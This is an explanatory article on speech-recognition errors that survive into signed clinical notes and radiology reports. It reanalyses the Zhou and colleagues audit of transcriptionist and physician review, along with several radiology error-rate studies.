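# Speech recognition errors that remain in signed clinical notes and radiology reports

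## How does a dictated note become a signed record?

Clinical documentation is the written account of a patient's care, including notes of office visits, reports on operations and scans, and discharge summaries. Many clinicians dictate these documents instead of typing them, and in many hospitals speech recognition (SR) software turns their spoken words into a first draft. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Signing, or sign-off, makes the text the official record and gives it legal weight. Other clinicians and billing staff then work from it, and patients can often read it too.

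A retained error is one that is still in the document after sign-off. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) describes a signed note in which the software had transcribed the physician's "groin mass" as "grown mass". The route a dictation takes determines how many people have the chance to remove such an error and what material they have in front of them when they do.

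### Three routes to the signature

Suppose a neurologist dictates the sentence "There is no facial hypomimia." Hypomimia is a loss of facial expression, a common sign of Parkinson's disease.

The oldest route is human transcription. Doctors recorded their notes on cassette tapes, according to *The Evolution of Speech Recognition*, a short history from KLAS, a firm that surveys buyers of health software. A medical transcriptionist, a worker trained to type or correct dictated clinical text, listened to the tape and typed the note. The transcriptionist can replay the neurologist's dictation but has not examined the patient. If she doesn't know the word "hypomimia", she can look it up, guess, or leave a gap. She can also query the content. In *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, the Philadelphia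 neuroradiologist Adam Flanders recalls that radiologists often relied on "savvy medical transcriptionists" to spot errors and omissions and send the report back before release. The neurologist then reads the typed page, using the chart and her memory of the visit, including what she saw in the patient's face.

Back-end SR still uses a transcriptionist, but to edit a draft instead of typing the note from scratch. *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, Zhou's final report on a project that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded from 2015 to 2019, describes the steps. The physician dictates into a telephone, a remote SR engine produces a draft, a transcriptionist edits the draft, and the physician gives it a final review and signs it. If the draft reads "There is no facial Miami", the transcriptionist can notice the error because the sentence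 makes no sense or because the recording has a different word.

Having both the text and the sound helps an editor, but the draft can also mislead. In *Back-end Speech Recognition Implementation Best Practices* (2016), the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), the transcriptionists' professional body, says that a typist listens, interprets and types, while an editor reads, listens, interprets and edits all at once and has to resist "the power of suggestion" in the words already on the screen. On its web page *Speech Recognition Technology*, AHDI attributes this danger to not typing each word, which makes it easier for editors to believe that they have seen what they heard. AHDI has an interest in presenting editing as skilled work, and it offers no measurements here. The mechanism is still plausible, because an editor, unlike a typist who has to produce every word, can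 let a word through by doing nothing.

For this reason, hospitals do not have to send every draft to an editor. AHDI suggests sending drafts only for speakers whom the engine recognises above a set accuracy, such as 90%, and switching speech recognition off for people who eat, hold conversations or keep changing their minds while dictating. Some systems also let the editor reject a bad draft and type the report from scratch.

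In the 217 back-end notes that Zhou and colleagues audited, the edited text came back after a median of about one hour. The physicians then took a median of 23 hours and 25 minutes to sign, and a mean of more than four and a half days. The slowest signature took 146 days. Other users of the electronic record could read the unsigned notes in the meantime. By the time our neurologist opens the text, she may remember the patient well but hardly remember her own wording.

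A check may also be skipped even when it is part of the workflow. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks around it for the physician to fill. Zhou and colleagues found such marks still in 16 of the 217 signed notes (7.4%), and in three cases the missing word mattered clinically. Noticing the marks requires neither medical knowledge nor the recording, so at least some of these physicians probably signed without reading the whole note.

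Front-end SR removes the transcriptionist. The neurologist dictates into a field of the electronic record, "There is no facial Miami" appears on her screen within moments, and she corrects it herself. Reid Coleman, a physician at the SR vendor Nuance, told Radiology Today that the note becomes part of the patient's record as soon as the physician signs. She can check the text while her memory of the dictation is freshest, but she compares it with what she meant to say, and no one else listens to the dictation or reads the text.

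A radiologist may not watch the words appear while dictating. David Yousem, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins, told RSNA that he would rather finish a report without looking at the dictation, so that his eyes stay on the images. This is a sensible way to read a scan, but it means that any proofreading has to happen in one pass at the end.

### The move to front-end SR

Radiology was the first specialty to adopt speech recognition. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) dates its use there to 1981. Adoption was slower elsewhere, and cost drove much of it. According to KLAS, doctors liked sharing the burden with transcriptionists, but many hospitals and clinics found this costly, and handing transcription to doctors became popular.

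In 2012 back-end SR was still the growing method. A physician assistant and transcriptionist interviewed in *Method Matters* (Chavis, 2012), an article in the trade magazine For The Record, said that most organisations would like to move to front-end SR and drop much of their transcription, but that many physicians would resist so large a change. A year later the magazine (For The Record, 2013) quoted an emergency physician in California whose department already used SR for everything. Zhou reports that by 2019 front-end SR had become the main type at both of the AHRQ project's sites, Partners HealthCare in Boston and UCHealth in Colorado.

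The 217 notes date from 2016 and went through back-end SR, in which a professional editor revised the software's draft before it was signed. Within about three years, the two health systems that supplied the notes no longer usually used such an editor, so the evidence may not apply to later notes.

### How the software chooses its words

An SR engine of the classic kind searches for the word sequence that is most probable given the sound. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) sets out the standard formula. Write A for the sound and W for a candidate sequence of words. By Bayes' rule,

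P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the engine can ignore it and look for the W with the largest product P(A | W) × P(W). The acoustic model estimates P(A | W), how likely the sound is if the speaker said those words. The language model estimates P(W), how likely those words are to occur together. A lexicon connects the two models by listing the speech sounds that make up each word.

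*Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* gives the example of an engine that has recognised "He ate the" and must choose between "teach" and "peach", which fit the next sound equally well. Suppose the acoustic model gives both words a probability of 0.3, while the language model gives "peach" 0.002 and "teach" 0.00001 (the figures are invented). Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0006 for "peach" and 0.000003 for "teach", so the engine chooses "peach", which scores 200 times higher.

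That works only if the right word is in the dictionary. *Techniques for Vocabulary Expansion in Hybrid Speech Recognition Systems* (2020) explains that the engine usually replaces a missing word with shorter words that sound similar. In the notes that Zhou and colleagues audited, for example, "driving a Camry" became "driving an Academy", and "lamotrigine therapy", treatment with a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, became "layman will try therapy".

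Every word in those mistakes is spelled correctly, so a spelling checker does not flag them. Zhou calls them real-word errors and explains that the software can only write words that are in its dictionary. People who type also misspell words. One transcriptionist in the audit typed "hom" for "him", which any spelling checker would flag.

Zhou divides real-word errors by how much a reader must know to notice them. A reader with no medical training would notice that "There is no facial Miami" is wrong. "She is on lasix" is a plausible sentence, since Lasix is a common diuretic, but the physician had said "lithium", a treatment for bipolar disorder. Only someone who knows that the patient has bipolar disorder, from the rest of the note or from having met her, has a reason to doubt the word. The language model helps somewhat with the first kind of error but little with the second, because both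 drug names are plausible after "She is on". As an engine gets better at producing likely sentences, a larger share of its remaining errors should be of the second kind.

Newer engines depend less on a dictionary. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) traces the change from these multi-part systems to end-to-end models, which are single neural networks that convert sound to text. The best known is OpenAI's Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Many of these models build words from fragments, so they can write terms that no word list contains. Their output is still mostly ordinary, correctly spelled words, so a spelling checker is unlikely to be much better at catching their errors. Alabbad and Alhoshan also note a newer concern, hallucination, in which the model writes words that nobody spoke.

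### What counts as an error, and how to count it

A transcription error is a difference between what the clinician said and what the document contains. A diagnostic error is a mistake in the clinician's own perception or judgement. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour and dictates "No mass", the report contains a diagnostic error even if the software transcribes every word correctly. If she correctly sees that there is no mass and says so, but the software drops the "No", the report contains a transcription error. Yousem gives RSNA that lost "No" as an example of a single word with consequences for a patient, along with "hyper" for "hypo" and centimetres for millimetres. The two sorts of error can look identical on the page, so an auditor needs a reference standard to tell them apart. This is whatever the auditor compares the document with, which may be the audio, the images, the chart, or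 the text alone.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a pharmacy or medical student played each recording repeatedly at different speeds and wrote out what the physician had said, using the transcriptionist's version as a guide and the patient's chart to settle inaudible words. Compared with such a transcript, an insertion is an added word, as when "There is distal biliary obstruction" became "There is no distal biliary obstruction". A deletion is a missing word. The software's draft left "PRN" (as needed) out of one order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and the error remained in the signed note after both the transcriptionist and the physician had reviewed it. A substitution is one word in place of another, as when "Rapamune", a drug against transplant rejection, became "Verapamil", a heart drug.

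The word-level error rate adds the three together and divides by the length of the dictation:

errors per 100 words = 100 × (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in the reference transcript

Here is an invented note of 20 words, as the physician dictates it:

> She is on lithium. There is no facial hypomimia. No tremor at rest. Follow up with me in three months.

And the software's draft:

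> She is on Lasix. There is no facial Miami. Tremor at rest. Follow up with me in the three months.

The draft has two substitutions ("Lasix", "Miami"), one deletion ("No") and one insertion ("the"). That is four errors in 20 dictated words, or 20 per 100. The physician skims the text, fixes "Miami", deletes "the" and signs. The signed note retains two errors, or 10 per 100 dictated words.

The document error rate is the percentage of documents in a batch that contain at least one error. Suppose the clinic produces four more notes that day, each 20 words long and free of errors from the start. The physician's review lowers the word-level rate across the five notes from 4 to 2 per 100, but the document error rate stays at 20% because one of the five notes still contains errors. If the two remaining errors were in different notes, the word-level rate would still be 2 per 100, but the document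 error rate would be 40%.

Neither measure distinguishes a stray "the" from the wrong drug. To measure severity, auditors count clinically significant errors, which some studies call major, material or critical, though definitions vary. Zhou and colleagues count an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's future care, either directly through a treatment decision or indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. Both retained errors in the invented note qualify, since one names the wrong drug and the other wrongly records a tremor. Whether "Miami" qualifies is arguable. In the audit, two physicians judged clinical significance independently and agreed 85.7% of the time.

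Even reviewers of this literature mix up the two rates. In *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) state in the introduction that 71% of the notes in an emergency department study contained at least one error, but in the results they list 71% as the word error rate of emergency department notes. A word error rate of 71% would mean about seven errors for every ten words dictated, and no physician could have signed notes like that. The figure is almost certainly the document error rate, mislabeled.

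## How many errors does each round of review remove?

An auditor can count the remaining errors from signed notes alone, but needs the text from before and after each review to count the errors each reviewer removed. Zhou and colleagues collected those versions for their 217 notes, in one of the first studies to follow errors through every stage of back-end SR.

### Three versions of each note

The team randomly selected notes of each type from those that physicians dictated in 2016. Partners HealthCare supplied 83 office notes, 44 operative notes (reports of surgery) and 40 discharge summaries. UCHealth supplied 15 operative notes and 35 discharge summaries. The 144 physicians who dictated them came from 35 specialties, not counting those whose specialty was unknown. Both health systems used Nuance's eScription, a back-end service. The average dictation was 507 words long and took just under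 six minutes.

For each note, the team had the software's draft, the transcriptionist's edited version, and the signed note. Two annotators, a computational linguist and a medical student, compared each version with the fresh transcript of the audio and marked the errors. They recorded changes of style and content separately, so grammar repairs by the transcriptionist and findings added by the physician before signing did not count as errors.

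The student who made the fresh transcript used the transcriptionist's version as a guide. If the transcriptionist misheard a word and the student accepted it, the audit would count the wrong word as correct. Replaying the audio and checking the chart make this less likely, but any remaining bias favours the transcriptionists.

| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
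| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 dictated words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with any error | 96.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

The paper gives the counts, and the share that each reviewer removed follows by arithmetic:

- Transcriptionists, all errors: (8,161 − 461) / 8,161 = 94%
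- Transcriptionists, clinically significant errors: (468 − 41) / 468 = 91%
- Physicians, all errors: (461 − 328) / 461 = 29%
- Physicians, clinically significant errors: (41 − 21) / 41 = 49%

Transcriptionists did nearly all of the correcting. The signed notes had 7,833 fewer errors than the drafts, and 7,700 (98%) of that reduction came before physicians opened the text. Physicians did better on clinically significant errors, removing about half of them. This may be because they read for medical meaning and cared less about minor errors such as a stray "the", but 41 errors are too few to be confident.

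The counts of clinically significant errors are also less stable than the counts of all errors. Payne and Zhou (2017), in *A National Web Conference on Improving Health IT Safety*, reported preliminary results from 169 notes, in which 40% of the software's drafts, or about 68, contained a clinically significant error. The final sample had 48 more notes. Even if all 48 drafts had such an error, the total would be about 116, but the published paper reports 138, so the team must have judged some of the same errors more strictly the second time. For all errors, review removed the same shares in the preliminary counts (6,703, then 411, then 291) as in the final ones, 94% in the first round and 29% in the second.

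### Office notes and hospital notes

The software's drafts had 9.1 errors per 100 words in discharge summaries, 7.0 in office notes and 5.6 in operative notes. After transcriptionists edited the drafts, all three types had between 0.4 and 0.5 errors per 100 words. The rates diverged again after physicians reviewed the notes. The removal shares in the table below are calculated from the published counts.

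| Note type | Errors in draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed | Removed by transcriptionists | Removed by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries (75) | 3,892 | 195 | 163 | 95% | 16% |
| Operative notes (59) | 1,756 | 138 | 112 | 92% | 19% |
| Office notes (83) | 2,513 | 128 | 53 | 95% | 59% |

The number of office notes with any error fell from 43 to 22, so the 59% figure for office notes reflects corrections to many notes, not the rewriting of one badly garbled note. The number of discharge summaries with any error fell only from 46 to 41.

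The study does not explain the difference. One guess is that physicians may have less reason to read a discharge summary closely because it is mainly for other people, whereas they often expect to see an office patient again and rely on their own note. The difference disappears for clinically significant errors, of which physicians removed 7 of 13 in discharge summaries, 5 of 11 in operative notes and 8 of 17 in office notes. In these small samples, physicians who signed hospital notes caught serious errors about as well as those who signed office notes, but left most of the trivial ones uncorrected.

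The paper gives the number of transcriptionist-stage errors in office notes as 239 in one table and 128 in another. Only 128 can be right, because 195, 128 and 138 add up to the published total of 461, and the office-note errors broken down by type also add up to 128. The preliminary results, which found 96 errors in the first 55 office notes, are consistent with this. If 239 were used, physicians would appear to have removed 78% of the errors in office notes.

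Two smaller mistakes in the paper's counts do not affect its conclusions. The paper reports that 129 of 217 edited notes (58.1%) had at least one error, but 58.1% of 217 is 126, which is also the sum of the counts for the three note types. It also lists 69 discharge summaries with a clinically significant error in the draft, but the count must be 68 to match the percentage beside it and the overall total.

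### Why 94% and 29% are not two marks on the same test

These removal shares are net figures. The paper counts the errors in each version but does not trace individual errors between versions, so an error that a reviewer introduced cancels one that the reviewer fixed. This hardly matters for the transcriptionists. Even if all 461 errors in the edited text were new, they would have removed 100% of the software's errors instead of 94%. The uncertainty is much larger for the physicians, who removed at least 133 of the 461 errors they received, or 29%. If they introduced 50 of the 328 errors in the signed notes, they removed 183, or 40%.

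Physicians could have introduced errors when they added information to 59 of the notes (27%) and changed the style of 71 (33%). They also deleted information from 37 notes (17%), which removed any errors in the deleted passages, whether or not the physician had noticed them. The net figure can therefore understate or overstate how many errors they caught by proofreading.

In a case Payne and Zhou describe, a physician dictated "celecoxib", a painkiller. Neither the software nor the transcriptionist recognised the name, so the transcriptionist left a blank between question marks. The signed note listed naproxen, a different painkiller. An error count would show no change, because the note had one error at that spot both before and after review. But the blank had made it clear that a drug name was missing, and a reader of the signed note had no reason to doubt the drug it listed.

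The physician also received a much cleaner text than the transcriptionist did. The transcriptionist's text had an error about every 14 words, while the physician's had one about every 240 words, or roughly two in a note of average length. Of the 217 notes, 91 reached the physician with no errors. A trained editor with the recording had already missed the errors that remained, and a larger share of them involved clinical information (26.9%, compared with 15.8% in the drafts).

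A second round of review could remove a much smaller share of errors just because the errors left are harder to spot. Suppose a draft has 1,000 errors, of which 920 are easy to spot and 80 are hard. A reader who catches every easy error and 30% of the hard ones removes 944, or 94%, and leaves 56. A second reader of equal ability then catches 30% of those 56. These rates are very close to the real figures of 94% and 29%, so the real fall is not, by itself, evidence that physicians are careless.

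The transcriptionists were probably still better proofreaders, because they had the recording and editing was their job. *Understanding the Work of Medical Transcriptionists in the Production of Medical Records*, an interview study, found that transcriptionists rely on several types of skill that speech recognition lacked.

These figures leave out some of the transcriptionists' work. An audit like Zhou's checks the note against the audio and treats whatever the physician said as correct, so if she dictates "left knee" when she means the right, a faithful transcript scores no error. A transcriptionist who queries the slip improves the note, but her audit score stays the same. Transcriptionists do notice such slips, and For The Record describes a study in which 79 expert transcriptionists logged the errors that physicians had made while dictating, in 2,391 files from one working day.

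### Errors that the transcriptionist had pointed out

The physicians left some errors that transcriptionists had already marked with a blank between question marks, so difficulty in spotting errors cannot explain all the ones that remained. These blanks stayed in 16 of the signed notes. The team found no sign in the patients' later records that the omissions had carried over.

Most notes probably had no marks to begin with, so 16 notes in 217 may understate how often physicians failed to fill them in. The share of marks that physicians filled in would be a better measure, but the paper doesn't report it. Zhou told the 2017 conference, in answers that AHRQ (2017) published under the same title, that her team "saw a lot of question marks".

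The paper's error categories give a rough minimum for the share of these marks that physicians left unfilled. The annotators had a category for the marks and for unintelligible text, which the published table combines with a few others, such as errors in names. The combined group has 35 errors in the edited notes, so if the annotators put every mark in its proper category, the physicians received at most 35 marks. They left at least 16 unfilled, one for each of the 16 notes, which is at least about 46% of the marks.

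That is a high share for errors so easy to see. The physician may have signed without reading the note, or may have seen the blank but signed anyway, no longer able to remember the word a day or more after dictating.

The paper calls the interval before the signature "physician review time", which is misleading because it measures how long the note went unsigned, not how long the physician spent reading it. A physician who signed after a week may have read the note for five minutes or not at all. The team did not report whether notes left unsigned for longer kept more errors, so the delay is only a possible cause of the remaining errors.

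Other errors passed both reviewers uncorrected. The software wrote "grown mass" for "groin mass", and neither the transcriptionist, who could hear the recording, nor the physician, who presumably knew where the mass was, fixed it. Payne and Zhou give another example from a note about a patient's menstruation, "Continues to have daily standing", where the physician had said "staining". They also describe a gluten allergy that the software left out and neither reviewer restored.

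### Two institutions with the same software

Zhou and colleagues compared the two health systems but labeled them only A and B. The software's drafts had 7.6 errors per 100 words at A and 6.6 at B, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .10). After transcriptionists edited the drafts, B had the higher rate, with 0.7 against 0.3 at A. In the signed notes, the rate was about three times as high at B as at A (0.6 against 0.2, P = .003).

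Part of this gap may come from the mix of notes. All the office notes came from Partners, and office notes had the lowest final error rate. If Partners is institution A, the mix could account for roughly 0.15 of the 0.4-point gap in signed notes. It accounts for very little of the gap after editing, when office notes averaged 0.3 errors per 100 words and other notes averaged 0.4.

Most of the difference therefore seems to have arisen when the transcriptionists edited the notes. The software was the same, so the likelier causes are the editors, the quality of the recordings or the time that editors had for each note. According to the paper, hospitals usually fix the turnaround time in their contract with the transcription vendor, but it has no data on whether the editors at B worked under more pressure. The physicians' review lowered the error rate by about 0.1 on average at both institutions,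 so it did not make up for the weaker editing.

### Physicians without a transcriptionist

The signed notes in this study had been reviewed twice, but later writers do not always mention the first review. For example, in *For the record*, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) review AI tools that write clinical notes for dentists and other clinicians. In a passage on how clinicians edit and approve drafts, they write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

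In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after review by a transcriptionist and then a physician. The number of such notes fell from 138 to 32 after the transcriptionist's review and to 17 after the physician's, so 88% of the reduction (106 of 121 notes) came at the transcriptionist's stage. An AI draft that goes straight to a clinician skips that stage, so the overall fall doesn't show what the clinician's review would achieve.

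The signed rate of 0.3 errors per 100 words can't be used for front-end speech recognition, where physicians correct the draft alone, because a professional editor had cleaned those notes first. Physicians working alone should remove a larger share of errors than the 29% they removed after the editor, who had already fixed most of the easy ones. They should therefore leave fewer than about 5.3 errors per 100 words, which is the software's 7.4 minus 29%.

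In a small experiment described in Zhou's final project report, ten physicians dictated fictional notes with front-end SR while researchers recorded their screens. The software made 63 errors, and the physicians corrected 37 of them (59%). None of the 26 errors they missed involved a medical term, though some involved negation. The recordings let the researchers count corrections directly instead of inferring them from the net change in errors. The physicians knew they were being recorded, so they may have proofread more carefully than usual.

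The Joint Commission (2015), which accredits US hospitals, quotes figures showing that 90% of dictations made with voice recognition contained errors before the physician signed them and 35% did afterwards. The drop was smaller in Zhou's study, where the physicians' review lowered the share of notes with errors from 58.1% to 42.4%. The Joint Commission's figures appear to describe physicians who corrected the software's text themselves, and they don't include the number of errors in each document.

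Even the 59% from the experiment cannot simply be applied to Zhou's drafts, because that would leave about 3 errors per 100 words, far more than researchers have found in real front-end notes. One reason, Payne and Zhou suggest, is that front-end software can adapt to the individual physician's voice and may produce a cleaner draft. They also cite an audit of 100 emergency department notes from December 2012, which physicians had dictated with front-end SR, corrected and signed. Those notes retained 0.9 errors per 100 words, three times the rate in the notes that a transcriptionist had edited, although the specialty, year and software also differed.

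## How often do signed radiology reports contain errors?

Most of the evidence on clinicians who correct dictated text on their own comes from radiology. Radiologists started using speech recognition early and had strong reasons to give up typists. The first systems required speakers to pause between words, but du Toit and colleagues date the first programs for continuous speech to 1994, and by 1999 the best systems were claimed to be 99% accurate. Digital imaging then let referring doctors open a scan as soon as it was complete. According to *Radiology reporting*, a paper on how the radiologist's report has changed, fast delivery became a measure of a department's performance, often without regard to the quality of the reports. At Cork University Hospital in Ireland, speech recognition cut the average wait for an inpatient's report from two or three days to three or four hours, according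 to *Error rate analysis proves vital to improve speech recognition*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. Other departments had little choice because they were short of typists. Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town, where du Toit's team worked, had two transcriptionists for more than 160,000 examinations a year.

Radiologists mostly use front-end SR. Their reports are easy to audit because hospitals store them centrally and can retrieve a few hundred at a time. The auditor is usually a colleague who reads the signed report without the recording and so catches only errors evident from the text. Even so, most of these audits found at least one error in roughly 10% to 40% of self-edited reports.

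### Speech recognition compared with transcription

Strahan and Schneider-Kolsky (2010), in *Voice recognition versus transcriptionist*, checked 50 SR reports and 50 transcribed reports of MRI scans from each of two radiologists for typographical errors. One radiologist had errors in 42% of SR reports and 6% of transcribed reports, and the other had errors in 30% and 8%. The SR reports were final immediately, while the transcribed reports took an average of 89 hours for one radiologist and 39 for the other. But in timed weekend sessions, one of the radiologists completed only 8.6 reports an hour with SR, compared with 13.3 with a transcriptionist. Two radiologists are too few to represent the profession, but the gap in error rates was large for both.

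Sarah Basma and colleagues in Toronto counted only major errors, defined as those that affected understanding of the report and thus patient care, in 615 breast imaging reports from January 2009 to April 2010. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports*, 70 of the 308 speech recognition reports (23%) had a major error, compared with 12 of the 307 transcribed reports (4%). The reports came from complex cases that specialists discussed at joint meetings, so both rates may be higher than in routine breast imaging. The team also counted some wrong verb tenses and punctuation errors as major. This inflates the rates more than the gap between them, because the same rule applied to both groups.

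Press accounts of this study differ on the size of the gap. Medical Xpress' *Error rate higher in breast imaging reports generated by automatic speech recognition* (2011) gives it as nearly six times, which is the ratio of the two percentages, while AuntMinnieEurope gives it as eight times. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the higher figure comes from an analysis that adjusted for the radiologist's academic rank and other factors. It is probably an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an error (reports with an error divided by reports without one) and is larger here than the ratio of percentages. The unadjusted odds ratio is 7.2.

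At Tygerberg, du Toit and colleagues compared the first 300 speech recognition (SR) reports and the first 300 transcribed reports of March 2010, six weeks after SR came into full use. One reader looked for errors, and three senior radiologists agreed on which were clinically significant, meaning they could confuse clinicians or affect a patient's treatment. Errors appeared in 25.6% of SR reports and 9.3% of transcribed reports, and clinically significant errors in 9.6% and 2.3%. Radiologists could choose either method, so the two sets may have differed in who dictated them or which cases they covered. English was not the transcriptionists' first language, so they had no obvious language advantage.

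The rates were much lower in an audit that began after clinicians at Aberdeen Royal Infirmary in Scotland complained about errors in SR reports. McGurk and colleagues checked reports from one week in May 2002 and found errors in 56 of 1,160 SR reports (4.8%) and 15 of 727 transcribed reports (2.1%), according to AuntMinnie. Three radiologists judged that none of the errors would have changed a patient's treatment, but 37 reports contained something unclear, such as "the liver is empty-handed dense".

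In all four comparisons, the SR reports lacked both a human typist and a second person to check them, so the two effects can't be separated. Momenin, Abdollahi Mofakham and colleagues (2012) separated them in *Voice Recognition vs Transcriptionist for Radiology Reporting*. They sampled 100 chest X-ray reports by five radiologists from each of four stages in a department's history. When the department introduced SR but kept transcriptionists to correct the drafts, the error rate was slightly lower than under traditional transcription. When radiologists took over the correcting, the rate rose to 2.5 times as high. Major errors remained rare, affecting two reports three months after SR came in and one after two years. The increase therefore seems to come from losing the transcriptionists' corrections, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that transcriptionists removed 94% of the software's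 errors.

### A practice where transcription did no better

John Floyd, a partner in a group of 24 radiologists in Iowa, reported the opposite result at the 2007 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). His practice had adopted SR that January, and its radiologists edited more than 97% of their own reports. Health Imaging's *Speech recognition demonstrates fewer errors than transcribed reports* reports that the practice compared 498 SR reports with traditional transcriptions of the same reports and found errors in 9% of the SR versions and 13% of the transcribed ones. Errors serious enough to need an addendum, a correction attached to a signed report, appeared in 0.6% of the SR versions and 2% of the transcribed ones. A separate check of 514 reports at one of the group's hospitals found an error rate of 9.7% for both methods.

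Floyd's claim was weaker than the headline. He said that the speech recognition error rate was "not statistically different from, and may be better than" the rate for transcription. The difference in serious errors is about three reports versus ten.

Floyd's sample had some advantages over the others because it covered every radiologist in the practice and did not concentrate on complicated cancer cases. The practice's 9% error rate with SR was not unusual for self-edited reports, but its transcribed reports had a higher error rate than those in the four other studies that gave one. Switching to SR may not reduce accuracy in a department whose transcribed reports are already poor, but the risk is greater in one with good transcriptionists. Floyd's result comes from a conference presentation about one practice, so it does not outweigh the other comparisons, but it shows that SR does not always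 increase the number of errors.

### Rates in self-edited reports

The largest audit of dictated reports comes from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Every month from January 2011 to April 2014, transcriptionists there proofread a random 5% of each radiologist's signed reports. In *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* (2015), Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai analysed the results for 213,977 reports by 147 radiologists. They found errors in 9.7% of the reports and "material" errors in 1.9%.

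The 9.7% comes from a large random sample, so it is a better estimate of the error rate in everyday reporting than rates from a few hundred cancer scans. The 1.9% rate of material errors may understate how often errors could harm a patient. The proofreaders called an error material if they could not readily work out the intended meaning from the rest of the report. By that test, a garbled phrase is material, but an error that leaves a plausible sentence, such as a dropped "no", may not count.

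The 9.7%, however, includes errors that the software probably did not make. In almost half of the faulty reports, the worst problem was a spelling error, which the team took as a sign that many radiologists prefer to type. Without those reports, the rate would be about 5%.

Leslie Quint and colleagues at the University of Michigan found a far higher rate of errors that could mislead. They read 256 reports of CT scans from April 2006 to February 2008, alongside the images, for patients discussed at weekly chest cancer conferences. They counted an error as significant if it could convey incorrect or confusing information. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors*, 59 reports, "or 22%", contained 96 such errors. Later papers also quote 22%, although 59 of 256 is 23%. The reports were long and complex, so Quint's team warned that shorter ones might have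 given a different rate. One colleague then checked 100 of his or her own reports, chosen at random, and found significant errors in 25%.

In an audit at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia, Ronald Dolin reviewed 395 consecutive reports that 41 fully qualified radiologists had signed in February and March 2006. He found 239 errors in 146 reports, so 37% of the reports contained at least one error. Dolin alone decided which errors were significant, and he counted 40, or 17% of the errors. Some members of his audience thought he should have counted more. Those 40 errors can affect at most 40 reports, which is 10% of the sample. AuntMinnie's *Speech recognition technology shows double-digit error rate* mistakenly applies the 17% to reports when it opens by stating that almost one in five had a significant error.

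The highest rate comes from the University of Maryland, where Zombor Zoltani and colleagues found errors in 68% of more than 17,000 finalised reports, according to Health Imaging's *RSNA*. They counted formatting and punctuation errors, which Ringler and colleagues largely left out. Potentially confusing errors affected 2,709 reports, about 15% of the sample.

British and Irish audits have produced lower figures. The Royal College of Radiologists publishes a template for such audits, *Voice Recognition System Report Accuracy*. The college's 2016 guidelines say that fewer than 5% of reports should contain any error and none should contain a major error, meaning one that leaves the report making no sense. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *UKRC* (2017), Abul Haque and colleagues at Queen's Hospital in Burton-upon-Trent tested their seven radiologists against this standard. They checked 336 reports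 from early 2016, taking 12 of each of four imaging types per radiologist, and found errors in 42 (12.5%). Of those, 36 had only minor errors, five had wrong words that made the report harder to interpret, and one made no sense.

In Cork, Maria Twomey and colleagues checked 350 CT reports of cancer patients from 2008 to 2011. They found errors in 12% and errors that could significantly alter treatment in 3%. The rate of serious errors was about an eighth of that in Quint's audit of the same kind of scans, but Quint's definition was wider because it included anything confusing.

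### CT and MRI reports have more errors than X-ray reports

Cross-sectional imaging, such as CT and MRI, shows the body in slices and usually requires a longer report than a plain X-ray. Ringler and colleagues found that the error rate was 3.4 times as high in cross-sectional reports as in plain X-ray reports, and the odds of an error were 3.72 times as high. If neither figure is adjusted for other factors, they imply that about 3% to 4% of X-ray reports had errors, compared with about 10% to 14% of cross-sectional reports.

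*Non-Clinical Errors Using Voice Recognition Dictation Software for Radiology Reports*, by Chang, Strahan and Jolley, found the same pattern at higher rates. The study examined 1,010 reports that 19 radiologists in Melbourne had finalised in 2008. Errors appeared in 11% of the 379 plain X-ray reports and 36% of the 631 others, which included ultrasound, CT and MRI. A passage from the paper in Health Imaging's *JDI* gives the X-ray rate as 6%, which would make the contrast larger.

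MRI reports often have the highest error rates. In Basma's breast imaging study, 35% of speech recognition reports of MRI scans had a major error, compared with 15% for mammograms. Among transcribed reports, the rates were 7% for MRI and zero for mammograms. Pavan Najran and Nick Watson audited four days of reports by senior radiologists in North Staffordshire, England, and found error rates of 32% for MRI, 23% for CT and 7% for plain X-rays, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CT, MRI account for most speech recognition errors*. Only one of 83 ultrasound reports had an error.

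Length could explain much of the difference between CT and X-ray reports. If 3.5% of X-ray reports contain an error, a CT report is 3.6 times as long, and every line has the same risk of an error, then 1 − 0.965^3.6, or 12%, of CT reports would contain an error. That is within the range that the Mayo figures imply. Ringler and colleagues suggest length as a factor but did not measure it. A radiologist may proofread CT reports as carefully as X-ray reports and still sign more errors in them, because there is more text in which to miss one.

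The Mayo team also found that the odds of an error were 1.91 times as high in reports of procedures as in reports of diagnostic scans, and 1.55 times as high when a radiologist reinterpreted a scan from another institution. In contrast, Basma's team found that reports of interventional procedures had the lowest rate of major errors of any type, at 13% of speech recognition reports.

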